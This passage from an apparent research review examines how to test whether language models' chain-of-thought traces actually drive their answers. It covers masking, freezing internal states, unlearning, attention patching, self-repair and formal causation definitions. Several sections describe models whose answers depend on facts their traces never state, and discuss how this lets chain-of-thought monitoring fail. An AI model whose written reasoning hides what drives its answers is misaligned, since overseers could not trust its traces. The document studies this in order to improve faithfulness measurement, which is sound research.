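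They suggest that heavy masking makes it hard for the model to keep to the correct decision. But chance alone can't explain why the answers differed 65% of the time. The fully masked model was right 71.4% of the time, so if the new question had no influence, the two answers would agree at least 51% of the time (0.714²) and differ at most 49%. Some information about the new question must have reached the model's answer despite the mask. It probably came through the trace-position states, which the model recomputes when the question changes, and any unmasked tokens between the question and the trace.

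### Freezing the trace while the question changes

An experimenter can stop that leak by holding the states fixed as well as the words. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* to find out how particular facts about a patient influenced a diagnosis.

Their model, Qwen3-8B, chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts. Two of these were the patient's sex and whether the record contained a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Including either one made the right diagnosis more likely for some patients, but the traces almost never used them in the reasoning. These two facts might have influenced the answer directly, or influenced the trace without appearing in its argument.

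For each fact, the experiment went as follows:

1. Leave the fact out of the prompt and generate 1,000 traces for each patient.
2. Stop each trace at 20 evenly spaced points and ask for an immediate answer. Find the earliest point after which the model's leading answer no longer changes.
3. At that point, insert the fact into the prompt, but keep the words of the trace and their stored states as they were. Recompute only the last token before the answer.

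Any change in the probability of the right diagnosis is the fact's direct effect. The researchers compared it with the total effect, which is the change when the model has the fact from the start and writes its own trace. The direct effect was about 7% of the total for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

This isolates the route from the question to the answer that avoids both the words and the states of the trace. The frozen-route test does the reverse by changing the trace and freezing the direct route's contribution. Bürger and colleagues conclude that most of the influence could not be applied separately from the reasoning. The influence seems to have passed through the trace even though the trace did not present the fact as a reason.

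They also repeated the experiment with only the words held fixed, letting the model recompute the states with access to the new fact. The direct effects were then about 8% and 22% of the total. For the thyroxine query, the extra 8 percentage points reached the answer through the recomputed states of unchanged words. A mask on the answer's attention would not block this influence. The estimates are rough because they cover one diagnosis and only 13 or 14 patients per fact.

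The 7% and 14% may also be too low. By the time of the measurement, the trace has already reached an answer, which may leave the direct route little to change. Measuring at the earliest such point reduces this problem but does not remove it. When the trace is sufficient for the answer, a working direct route can go undetected, and the reverse can also happen.

The frozen states are actual values only for the run without the fact. To apply the modified definition to a run in which the model was given the patient's sex, one would freeze the states from that run and remove the fact.

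Freezing also requires controlling for rounding differences. Computing the same prompt within a text of a different length changed the rounding slightly, which shifted some probabilities by up to about 0.1. Bürger and colleagues avoided this by using texts of equal length. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the rounding differences for a direct effect.

None of these experiments includes the frozen-route test. To run it, the experimenter would have to save and restore what the answer received through attention, as in the reading check, but this time from the question. Saving the question's states would not be enough, because the question comes before the trace, so changing the trace does not change them.

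### Weakening the direct route

A model given a corrupted step may repair it using what it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore edit the model instead of the text in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They train the model to assign a lower probability to one sentence of a trace, changing only weights that earlier research had linked to stored facts. Then they ask for an answer with no trace. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

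They compared this with planting a mistake in the written trace, for four models on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and planted mistakes changed 16.2%. The side effects were small. The same model kept 98.3% of its answers to other questions from that set, and its score on a general exam fell by 0.1 points.

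Unlearning targets the direct route, which makes corrupted-trace tests hard to interpret because it can produce the answer without the trace. But the altered model answers without a trace, so the result can't show that the original answer depended on the written text. It shows that the direct route relied on knowledge that the trace also expresses, which is better evidence that the trace was accurate than that the answer depended on it. A test that blocks the direct route would give the altered model an intact trace and a corrupted one, and compare its answers.

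Even then, the block would be partial. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 43.2% on average for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, so much of the knowledge may remain. Unlearning also changes the model's equations, whereas a contingency only sets variables within them. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer may mean the model had several valid ways to reach it. They study only questions for which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and these are the cases where a direct route can supply the answer.

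Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, weakens the direct route at the output. For a question q and a trace r, the method gives each possible next token y the score

p(y | q, r) × p(y | q, r) / p(y | q),

and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Tokens that the trace makes more likely gain, and tokens that the question alone already made likely lose.

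Suppose a corrupted trace gives 18 when the right answer is 17. With the question and the trace, the model gives 17 a probability of 0.6 and 18 a probability of 0.4. With only the question, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 for 17 and 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 for 18. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives 18 a probability of 0.8.

Yamaguchi gave Qwen3-8B school-maths problems with traces taken from unrelated problems. The model still answered 43.4% correctly, not far below its 50.1% with no trace. Under the new scoring, accuracy with unrelated traces fell to 27.8%, while accuracy with the model's own traces rose slightly, from 89.2% to 89.9%.

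This is an easy way to make answers more sensitive to the trace, but it's a poor substitute for a block. It changes nothing inside the network, so the direct route still contributes to p(y | q, r). The subtraction also assumes that the question would contribute the same amount with or without the trace, which is false if the trace preempts the direct route. In the example, 18 got the highest score under the new scoring, although the model gave 17 a higher probability.

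### Choosing questions that need a trace

An experimenter can avoid altering the network to block the direct route by choosing questions where that route already fails. Bürger and colleagues call a trace necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer with probability below 0.01 when it has to respond immediately. If the direct route really is unavailable in the original run, a corrupt-only test is enough.

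A low probability without a trace shows only that the question alone is not enough. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that uses its trace to convert laboratory results into familiar units. It might then combine the results with the patient's age in a single step, taking the age straight from the question. The model needs its trace for the diagnosis, yet the age still influences the answer directly. They therefore ran the freezing experiment even on questions that had passed the 0.01 test.

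Testing the model with no trace can also understate how well it would do with a trace that contained nothing useful. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on their tasks, even though the filler was the same for every question. A better baseline would therefore include filler of about the same length as the trace. The method also supports conclusions only about hard questions, so it can't settle whether a model uses its trace on 3 × 4 + 5, where the direct route works.

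### What should the corrupted trace contain?

On ARC-Easy, a counterfactual trace changed 96.2% of the unmasked Llama model's answers, while a trace of dots changed only 4.2%.

A trace-first model would behave this way, following the trace when it reached a conclusion and working from the question when it did not. The mask results fit this explanation, since the dots changed far more answers once the model could no longer fall back on the question. But the results also fit a model that always combines both sources and gives more weight to the trace, or one that works from the question and uses the trace only when the two disagree. These models differ in how they produce the answer when the trace and the question agree, as they usually do in an ordinary run. The split result is therefore good evidence that Llama can use its trace, but it doesn't establish preemption.

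Llama may also have been copying. Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning that led to a different answer. If that reasoning ended by naming an option, Llama only had to repeat it. Copying is compatible with preemption, because a model that copies 17 from the last line of its trace has used the trace. But it has used only that line, and the earlier steps may have affected the answer only by leading to it. Removing the stated conclusion from the counterfactual trace would show whether the rest of the reasoning could still change the answer.

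The verdict can depend on which values T is allowed to take, as in the polluted river example. The Halpern–Pearl definitions require only that *some* other value of the candidate cause would have made a difference, so one successful counterfactual trace is enough. If T's possible values include such traces, the original trace passes the but-for test for about 96% of the questions, and no block is needed. If the only alternative is a row of dots, it passes for about 4%.

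The 96% figure is correct as a measure of dependence, but readers can easily infer too much from it. It would be just as high for a model that ignored its trace unless the trace contradicted the model's own answer. That model's answer depends on its trace the way a train's arrival depends on nobody pulling the emergency brake. Researchers can make the claim clearer by stating the alternative. By planting an 18, they can show that the model answered 17 rather than 18 because its trace contained 17 rather than 18. To show that the model could have got the answer from its trace when the question was no help, they need to block the direct route and compare the intact trace with one that supplies no answer.

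It is hard to write a trace that supplies nothing and does no damage. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication almost to zero because the model stopped giving short answers in the expected format. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3-8B in the CASE experiments. Dots changed 54.2% of its answers on ARC-Easy, but its early-answering score was only 0.021, even though that test includes an empty trace. After the training, and without the mask, dots changed only 4.4% of its answers. It seems more likely that the model learned to cope with dots than that it stopped depending on its reasoning. Counting malformed answers separately and trying more than one kind of filler would help distinguish these explanations.

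## Does blocking the direct route change the model being tested?

A blocked-route test is informative about the original model only if the block disables the direct route and leaves everything else working as before. Structural equations assume this, because Halpern and Pearl treat each equation as a distinct mechanism that an outside action can modify "without altering the others". If we set D to 0 in the trace-first model, RT = T still holds by assumption.

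Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many causal systems do not work like this. One of her examples is a toaster whose lever is bolted to the bread rack, so nothing in the working toaster moves the rack without the lever. She also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum, where getting through the cover to affect one part would affect all of them.

A neural network looks like a better fit for the assumption, because an experimenter can overwrite any number it computes without changing its weights. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph, and at that level of detail the assumption can't fail. But T, D, RT and RD each stand for a very large set of numbers, and an equation such as RT = T only summarises what the network does with them on ordinary inputs. A block can put the network into a condition where that summary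 is false, even though the weights are the same.

The attention mask is a simple example. Attention weights add up to 1, so masking the question raises all the others. Suppose that in one attention head, the answer's weights are 0.6 on the question, 0.3 on the trace and 0.1 on everything else. With the question masked, the trace's weight becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The experimenter only wanted to set D, but the mask has also more than doubled the weight on the trace.

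### States the network never produces

A network's internal states normally stay within a limited range, and an intervention can push them outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of the natural state (1, 0) with the second number of the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre. The network never produces this state, even though each of its numbers occurs in natural states.

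They found that three popular methods of intervention moved the states of real networks further than natural variation would. They point out that this doesn't make the results wrong, since a change that doesn't affect later layers is usually harmless. The problem arises when an unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally inactive.

To show this, they built a tiny network with three units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. They then shifted the two B inputs by the average difference between the classes. The network classified both as A, but one of them activated only the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone who watched only the output would think the experiment had revealed how the network recognises A.

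Some tests go far outside the natural range. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the internal representation of the last reasoning token before the answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of 768 dimensions for GPT-2 and 2,048 for a small Llama model, so its typical length was about 2,800 or 4,500. The latent reasoning states they measured had average lengths of 24 and 44.

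The accuracy of ordinary chain-of-thought models fell nearly to zero. This is weak evidence that their answers depended on what the token contained, because noise a hundred times larger than the signal could disrupt almost any model. Accuracy that survives the noise is much more informative. Cui and colleagues also tested models trained to reason in internal vectors instead of words. One still solved about 20% of school-maths problems with the noise, down from about 34% without it, so it must have had another way to reach those answers.

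### When other components compensate

In 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the right name. When they disabled those heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, did part of the copying instead.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each layer contributed directly to the *logit* of the model's preferred answer. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a token before converting scores into probabilities.

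Disabling a layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer's logit. Other layers that normally lowered that logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed these effects even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

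McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a small equation. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x equals u, and otherwise f equals u. If u is 1, then x = 1, f = 0 and y = 1. Setting x to 0 raises f to 1, so y stays at 1. Setting x to 0 while holding f at its recorded value of 0 lowers y to 0.

This is the trace-first model in different notation, and the second intervention is the frozen-route test. McGrath and colleagues ask whether an output should be attributed to the layer that had the effect in the intact network or to the layers that compensate when it is removed. They suggest Halpern's work on actual causation may help answer this. In their toy case, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts x as a cause because the output depends on x when f is frozen.

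Compensation like this does not violate the independence assumption, because the equation for f already includes the switch and the intervention does not change that equation. The experimenter is wrong only if their equations omit the switch.

#### Brakes and rescaling

Compensation can also come from weaker suppression rather than from a backup. *Copy Suppression* (2023) re-examined the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small and found that two "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the repair. These heads normally push down the score of a name that the model is about to copy, so they push it down less once the copying heads are removed. Other heads, which did not have this large negative effect in the intact model, started contributing only after the intervention.

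Part of the repair is even more mechanical. Before a model computes its logits, it divides its final internal state by a factor that grows with the state's size. Removing a component usually shrinks the state, so dividing by the smaller factor amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the resulting change in the logit as

(S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × ΔE,

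where L is the original logit, ΔE is the change in the head's own contribution, and S and S′ are the factors before and after the intervention. Suppose L is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The head seems to have contributed less than half of what it did, although no other component has responded to its removal.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Using a million tokens of ordinary training text, they also showed that self-repair occurs after the loss of a single head, not just a whole layer. The repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the model might recover almost nothing on one token and more than it had lost on another.

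Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In 2024 he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions inside a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect even when several favor the same output. A backup that restores 70% of a logit may therefore leave the answer unchanged but its probability measurably lower. But the 70% figure comes from disabling layers, and a corrupted trace could produce much more or much less compensation.

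#### Recovery from damaged text

Models can recover from corrupted input without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right next number. At the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position to its clean state had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an uncorrupted position had more effect, which suggests that the effects of the corruption had spread to other positions.

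"Restoration" may overstate what happens here. A sequence of 40 or more numbers that always rises by 2 contains the same information many times over, so a model can lose several numbers without having to restore anything. Traces are often redundant too, because they repeat totals and conclusions. Garg and Beck also found signs of recovery in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, where knowledge from training may have helped.

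### An edit that changes where the model looks

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether editing a trace changes how a model uses it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 three-digit addition problems, with traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 as the next total.

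For this step, the model wrote the total implied by the edit only 21.1% of the time. A corrupt-only test would suggest that the model mostly ignores the number that its written reasoning adds to. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detected an error and used information from elsewhere. When they let it continue freely after such edits, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand.

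To test this, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) during 20 other, unedited additions. All the traces had the same layout, so they could impose these patterns on the edited runs. As a control, they also imposed patterns from edited runs.

| Attention during the edited run | Model writes the total implied by the edit |
|---|---|
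| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |

The control makes this a strong result because it shows that attention patterns from other problems make the model follow the edit only when they come from runs where nothing was wrong. This experiment is also the closest of these to a frozen-route test. Editing the trace can't change the question's states, so fixing the attention weights also fixes what the step receives directly from the question. However, the weights here came from other additions.

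The model may not have used the question, however. The original 511 is still in the trace, at the end of the previous step, and the model could have used that copy instead. It would then still be relying on its written reasoning, but not on the number the researchers edited. The experiment also measured the next total in the trace, not the final answer.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the model's internal states one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the change at layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept its original total when the change was earlier or later. Most of the other steps showed this pattern less clearly, if at all. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and that late changes come after the model has determined its total.

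Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention can change the causal mechanism it is meant to measure. This is a fair warning, but an ordinary backup would explain the results equally well. A model might use a number when it fits the surrounding text and rely on other information when it doesn't. The edit would not change that rule, and the researchers' mistake would be to write an equation that covered only the case where the number fits.

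### A trace that matters only under the block

The Brown experiment shows how an edit can hide dependence, but blocking the direct route could also create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention should be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. It gives the example of patients who recover after being given a drug that does nothing, because being given the drug has a placebo effect.

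Masking the question can have a similar side effect, because it increases the weight on the trace. Suppose the original model never reads its trace, so that RT = 0. If the extra weight makes the model read it, the equation becomes RT = T while the mask is on. The blocked-route test then shows that the answer depends on the trace, which is true only of the masked model.

It is hard to tell whether blocking the direct route created the model's dependence on its trace or exposed an idle backup. If masking the question always makes the model use its trace, then RT = T ∧ ¬RD describes the model in both cases. But a real backup should also take over when the direct route fails for other reasons, such as when a question is too hard to answer directly or when the experimenter replaces the question's contribution instead of masking it. If the dependence appears under only one kind of block, that block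 probably created it.

The verdict for the original run is the same either way. RT was 0 in that run and the reading check holds it at 0, so the check gives the correct result, that the model did not use its trace.

### What controls can rule out

Researchers have several ways to check for these problems, and each deals with only some of them.

Making the same kind of change at a random position in the text shows whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this, the predicted answer appeared far less often, so general damage could not explain their main result. But a change at the right position may still activate a normally inactive pathway, which a control at a different position would not reveal.

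The CASE mask barely changed Llama's accuracy, which is good evidence that it did not break the model. But this is not evidence that the model kept using the same route, because a model that the block had forced onto an equally accurate backup route would also keep its accuracy.

Setting a component to zero can be a drastic change, so some tests use recorded values instead. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small model on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing its output triggered the rescaling effect on all of these tokens, while substituting its output from unrelated text triggered it on about 91%. Using an average is not always safer, because the model may never produce the average. In an example Mueller repeats, two neurons' values always lie on a circle, but their average is its centre.

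Freezing a route at its value from the original run avoids both problems, because the network did produce that value. But the network may never have produced it alongside a corrupted trace, just as (1, 1) combined two ordinary numbers in an unnatural way. The modified definition allows such combinations, and its result for Suzy and Billy depends on one. A network's response to an unfamiliar combination may reveal little about how the network normally works.

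An experimenter can also weaken the direct route in stages. Garg and Beck corrupted a model's internal state in a similar way, moving it 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the way from its clean version to its corrupted one. At 25%, the effect on the output was close to a straight-line prediction. At 100%, the departure from that prediction was several times larger in examples where the model failed than in those where it recovered. A similar sudden change while blocking the direct route would be a sign that a strong block may test something different from a weak one.

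The mask can create dependence on the trace gradually, so a smooth change doesn't rule out the mask as the cause. In the earlier example, where the trace had a weight of 0.3, halving the question's share before rescaling raises the trace's weight to 0.43, and removing that share completely raises it to 0.75. The experimenter could prevent this increase by keeping the original attention weights and replacing only the information that arrives from the question.

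Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moves the network's states from their natural range. They also trained interventions that kept the states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even with these interventions.

### Testing the tests on known cases

These controls can rule out particular mistakes, but they can't show that a test gives the right verdict. To show that, researchers need models whose route to the answer they already know. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that without such knowledge there is no gold standard, and that existing measures are only proxies. Two proxies that agree may both be right or may share a flaw.

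Most validation so far relies on proxies for the truth. Jia and colleagues, for example, ranked two models by their acknowledgement of hints. Their entropy and gradient measures recovered that ranking, but with only two models, a random ranking would match it half the time. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared 11 methods of detecting unfaithfulness in individual traces and found detection harder in subjects that depend on knowledge and with more advanced models. A direct route also seems most likely to be available in those cases.

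A better approach, which Mueller proposes, is to build small models that deliberately include overdetermination and preemption and see which methods detect them. Someone could build one network for each of the four models of a right answer described earlier, with an explicit switch that controls whether the answer draws on the trace, and run every test on all four. A blocked-route test should give a positive result for the idle trace, and the reading check should correct it. If the reading check failed on a network this simple, there would be little reason to trust it on a large one.

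Researchers can also edit a fact inside an existing model. If they change the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, a trace that places it in Rome should match what the model now uses better than one that places it in Paris, so a good measure should score it higher. But editing is another intervention, and the old fact may still be stored elsewhere in the model. This method also checks whether a trace's content is accurate, which is different from whether the answer depends on the trace.

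Training a model to use a particular route also doesn't guarantee that it will. Cui and colleagues studied four methods for training models to reason through internal steps. On a set of logic puzzles, most of the models did just as well when the researchers removed every step. Only the models trained with CoLaR, which trains the steps to match written reasoning closely, fell to roughly chance. A researcher who assumed that all of these models relied on their steps would have marked a test as wrong for correctly showing that most did not. The researcher can know the route by construction only by making the alternatives impossible, for example by leaving out the connections they would need.

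## Can such a test credit a reasoning step that did nothing?

A researcher with perfect control over every part of a network could still reach the wrong verdict if the test uses a wrong definition of causation. The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions let the researcher set other variables to values they never had. This reveals causes that a backup would otherwise hide, but it can also make an event that did nothing look like a cause, since almost any event would have mattered in some situation.

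The sufficiency condition is meant to prevent this. It rules out Billy's throw and the idle trace that a blocked-route test credits, but it fails in several other examples. The trace versions of those examples below apply the published definitions to new cases and do not come from the literature.

### The gun that nobody fired

Halpern describes a prisoner whom either of two people can kill. B can shoot him, but only if A has loaded B's gun, while C can load and fire a gun of his own. If D is the prisoner's death, the equation is

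D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C.

A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. C's shot passes the but-for test. A's loading contributed nothing, but the original definition counts it as a cause too:

1. Suppose that B shoots and C does not.
2. If A has not loaded the gun, the prisoner survives, so AC2(a) holds.
3. If A has loaded it, the prisoner dies, so AC2(b) holds.

The updated definition also requires the prisoner to die if we make only one of the two changes in step 1. If we stop C from shooting and leave B alone, B still does not shoot, and the prisoner survives although the gun is loaded. A's loading is therefore not a cause. Under the modified definition, A's loading is not even part of a cause, because saving the prisoner requires changing what C does, and that change is enough by itself.

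Suppose a model has to work out 18 × 5. It writes "18 × 10 = 180" but, instead of halving 180, it starts again with "20 × 5 = 100, and 100 − 10 = 90" and answers 90. Let A mean that the trace states the 180 correctly, B that the model halves it, and C that the second calculation is right. If we ignore the direct route, the answer is right when (A ∧ B) ∨ C, as in the story of the prisoner.

If a researcher deletes the second calculation and adds "Now halve that", the answer depends on the 180, and changing the 180 to 160 makes the model answer 80. But the edit created this dependence, because nothing in the original trace used the 180.

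The updated definition rejects the 180 only if the model would have ignored it even without the second calculation. Suppose instead that the model goes back and halves the 180 whenever the second calculation is missing, so that B = ¬C. Deleting the second calculation, making the model halve the 180, or doing both then leaves the answer right, so the updated definition counts the 180 as a cause. The modified definition still does not. Holding B at 0 and removing the second calculation makes the answer wrong even with the 180 left in place, so C = 1 is a cause on its own.

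Halpern corrects the original definition's verdict on the gun by adding a variable E = A ∧ B, for "B fires a loaded gun", so that D = E ∨ C. In the trace, E would mean that the model got 90 from the 180. E was actually 0, and if we set it back to 0, the intact 180 no longer produces the right answer. The sufficiency condition then fails whether or not the model would have gone back to the 180.

Halpern proves that adding variables can always remove a false cause that the original definition accepts and the updated one rejects. He admits that there may be no natural variable to add. There is a natural one in this case, but it is hard to record, like RT in the earlier models.

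#### Tests that supply the missing step

Tests that only corrupt text usually don't supply a missing step, but some tests can lead the model to supply it. Zhao and colleagues cut off the trace after the step they are scoring and add the words "The final result is". In the example, the model would have to answer right after "18 × 10 = 180", before the calculation it used. If it halved the 180 without writing that down, changing that number would change the answer, and an unused step would get a high score.

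The necessity measure in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* carries a similar risk because it lets the later steps change in response to the altered one. The new steps may use a number that the original ones did not. A sensible control is to also rewrite the later steps after the unaltered 180 and check whether the new steps use it.

This error does not seem to account for most of Zhao and colleagues' results. When they removed the highest-scoring steps from complete traces, accuracy fell quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring half had little effect. The high-scoring steps therefore mattered as a group to the finished traces, though some of them could have done nothing.

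Another of their experiments comes close to the contingency in which B shoots and C does not. They took traces with errors in the earlier steps and a correct self-check later on, where the final answer did not follow the check and was wrong. They then shifted the model's internal states at the check in a direction typical of high-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

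Let A be the correct check, B the model's use of it, and C the earlier steps being right. If the earlier steps were right and the model ignored the check, the original definition would often still count the check as a cause of the right answer. This assumes that steering the model towards the check would not have produced the right answer unless the check was correct. The updated definition would not count the check as a cause, because the model still ignored it when only the earlier steps were wrong. So traces probably contain steps like the loaded gun, and a researcher who can steer a model towards a step can easily make an unused one look useful.

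### A vote for the losing answer

Candidate A wins an election if A gets more votes than every other candidate. Suppose A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the 17 votes for A is a cause of the victory, and neither vote for B is.

Halpern also considers a case with a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. Under the original and updated definitions, the two votes for B are now causes of A's victory. The contingency moves eight votes from A to C, which leaves A ahead of C by 9 to 8. If one of B's supporters then switches to C, A and C tie, so A does not win. If that supporter stays with B, A wins, and still wins if any of the eight votes move back.

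Under the modified definition, we cannot move the eight votes, and no vote for B is even part of a cause. Any eight votes for A together are a cause, because moving all eight to B would make B win 10–9, while moving only seven would leave A ahead.

Suppose a system samples 19 traces for the same question and returns the most common answer. Seventeen traces end in 90 and two end in 80. If 80 and 90 were the only options, the two traces that ended in 80 would not be causes of the system's answer. But if the model can write any number, a third answer such as 75 is also possible, and both traces then count as causes of the answer 90 under the original and updated definitions. The verdict can therefore change with the format of the question even when the 19 traces are identical.

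This mistake is unlikely in practice, because a researcher would have to replace eight of the winning traces with traces that agreed on an answer no trace had given. A program that searched every contingency would find this case, but anyone who can see the 19 answers already knows which traces supported the winner. The problem also disappears if the system returns an answer only when more than half of all the traces agree on it, because a trace that switches from 80 to 75 then makes no difference to whether 90 wins.

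When the vote is close enough, however, a vote for a losing answer can be a cause of the result even under the modified definition. Suppose nine traces end in 90, eight in 75 and two in 80. If one of the last two had ended in 75, there would have been a tie, so its vote for 80 is a but-for cause of 90 winning under all three definitions. That seems fair, because the vote for 80 kept 75 from catching up. Halpern compares such cases to the claim that Al Gore lost the 2000 US presidential election because Ralph Nader took votes from him.

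### The river at three thresholds

In the earlier river example, company A dumped 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumped 60, and 80 were enough to kill the fish. Halpern also considers lethal thresholds of 120 and 50. If k is the threshold, the fish die when

A + B ≥ k.

Something similar happens inside a language model, which gives each possible next token a score. Suppose the direct route adds 100 points to the right answer's score and the trace adds 60. The model gives the right answer if that answer's total is at least k, which depends on the score of the best wrong answer. The trace then corresponds to company B.

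| Points needed | Without the trace (100) | Without the direct route (60) | Is the trace a cause? Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | Right | Wrong | Depends on the direct route's possible values | No |
| 50 | Right | Right | Yes | Part of one |

At 120 points, the answer needs both contributions, so each passes the but-for test and a corrupt-only test would detect the trace.

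At 50 points, either the direct route or the trace is enough to produce the answer. The original and updated definitions allow us to remove the direct route, and the answer then depends on the trace. The modified definition doesn't allow this, but under it the two together count as a cause, as lightning and a match did in the forest fire that either could have started.

At 80 points, the older definitions' verdict depends on what else the direct route could have supplied, as it did for company B. The trace is a cause only if that could have been at least 20 points but fewer than 80. Under the modified definition, removing the direct route is enough to make the answer wrong, so the trace is not even part of a cause. (This assumes that the direct route could have supplied nothing, which is the assumption Dyrkolbotn questioned in the poison case.)

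The modified definition gives odd verdicts across the rows of the table. The trace supplies the same 60 points each time, but it is a cause at 120, no part of a cause at 80, and part of a cause at 50. Dyrkolbotn gives a more extreme example, in which Jane is a cause of Bob's death if she gives him 1% of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him the other 99%, but not if Jane gives him 99% and Julie gives him a full dose. Dyrkolbotn would avoid the problem by treating any contribution to the outcome as a cause.

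This example is probably the most common of these in real networks, which add up many partial contributions. It is also the strongest case for the older definitions. A trace that supplied 60 of the 160 points did contribute, even if the model would have answered correctly without it. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat company B as a contributing cause of the fish dying. He suggests that a separate measure of blame, which accounts for uncertainty about how much each company dumped, might handle the case better than the definition of causation.

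For a trace, reporting the 60 points would be more informative than giving a yes or no. Contributions in a real network do not separate this neatly, because removing one component can change what another contributes. But a measured change in the answer's score would at least not disappear whenever the direct route was strong enough to produce the answer alone.

### Three switches and a lamp

Three switches each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp is on when at least two of them match:

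L = (A = B) ∨ (B = C) ∨ (A = C).

A is at 1, and the lamp is on because B and C match at −1. The original and updated definitions also count A's position as a cause, because if we move B to 1, it matches A, and moving A to 0 would then turn the lamp off. The modified definition doesn't let us move B when testing A, so it counts only the positions of B and C.

A system that samples three traces and answers only if at least two agree has the same structure. Suppose the traces end in 80, 90 and 90. Under the original and updated definitions, the trace ending in 80 is a cause of the system giving an answer at all, because whether it answered would have depended on that trace if one of the others had also ended in 80.

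This could mislead someone studying when the system answers and when it declines. Stating the outcome more precisely solves the problem. If the outcome is "the system answers 90", the trace that ended in 80 is not a cause under any of the definitions, because the other two traces must both end in 90 whatever that one ends in.

### What freezing gains and what it costs

Each of these verdicts relied on something that did not happen: B firing a shot, eight votes being moved, or a switch changing position. The modified definition excludes all of these contingencies because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, so the modeller doesn't have to add variables like E.

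The modified definition also makes a proposed cause easier to check. Given a set of variables to freeze, the researcher changes the candidate cause once and sees whether the outcome disappears. Under the updated definition, the outcome must also persist under every combination of partial changes. With 20 other variables, that could take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. Halpern proves that, in general, deciding whether something is a cause is computationally easier under the modified definition, though finding the right variables to freeze may still require a long search.

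The modified definition's main drawback appears with overdetermination. When the trace and the direct route both supply the answer and either would be enough, the trace is only part of a cause. Among the sampled traces, any eight of the 17 that ended in 90 are jointly a cause of the system's answer, which makes 24,310 different causes, none of them a single trace. A researcher who tested the traces one at a time would find that none of them mattered. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the 17 is a cause, which is simpler and probably closer to what most people would say.

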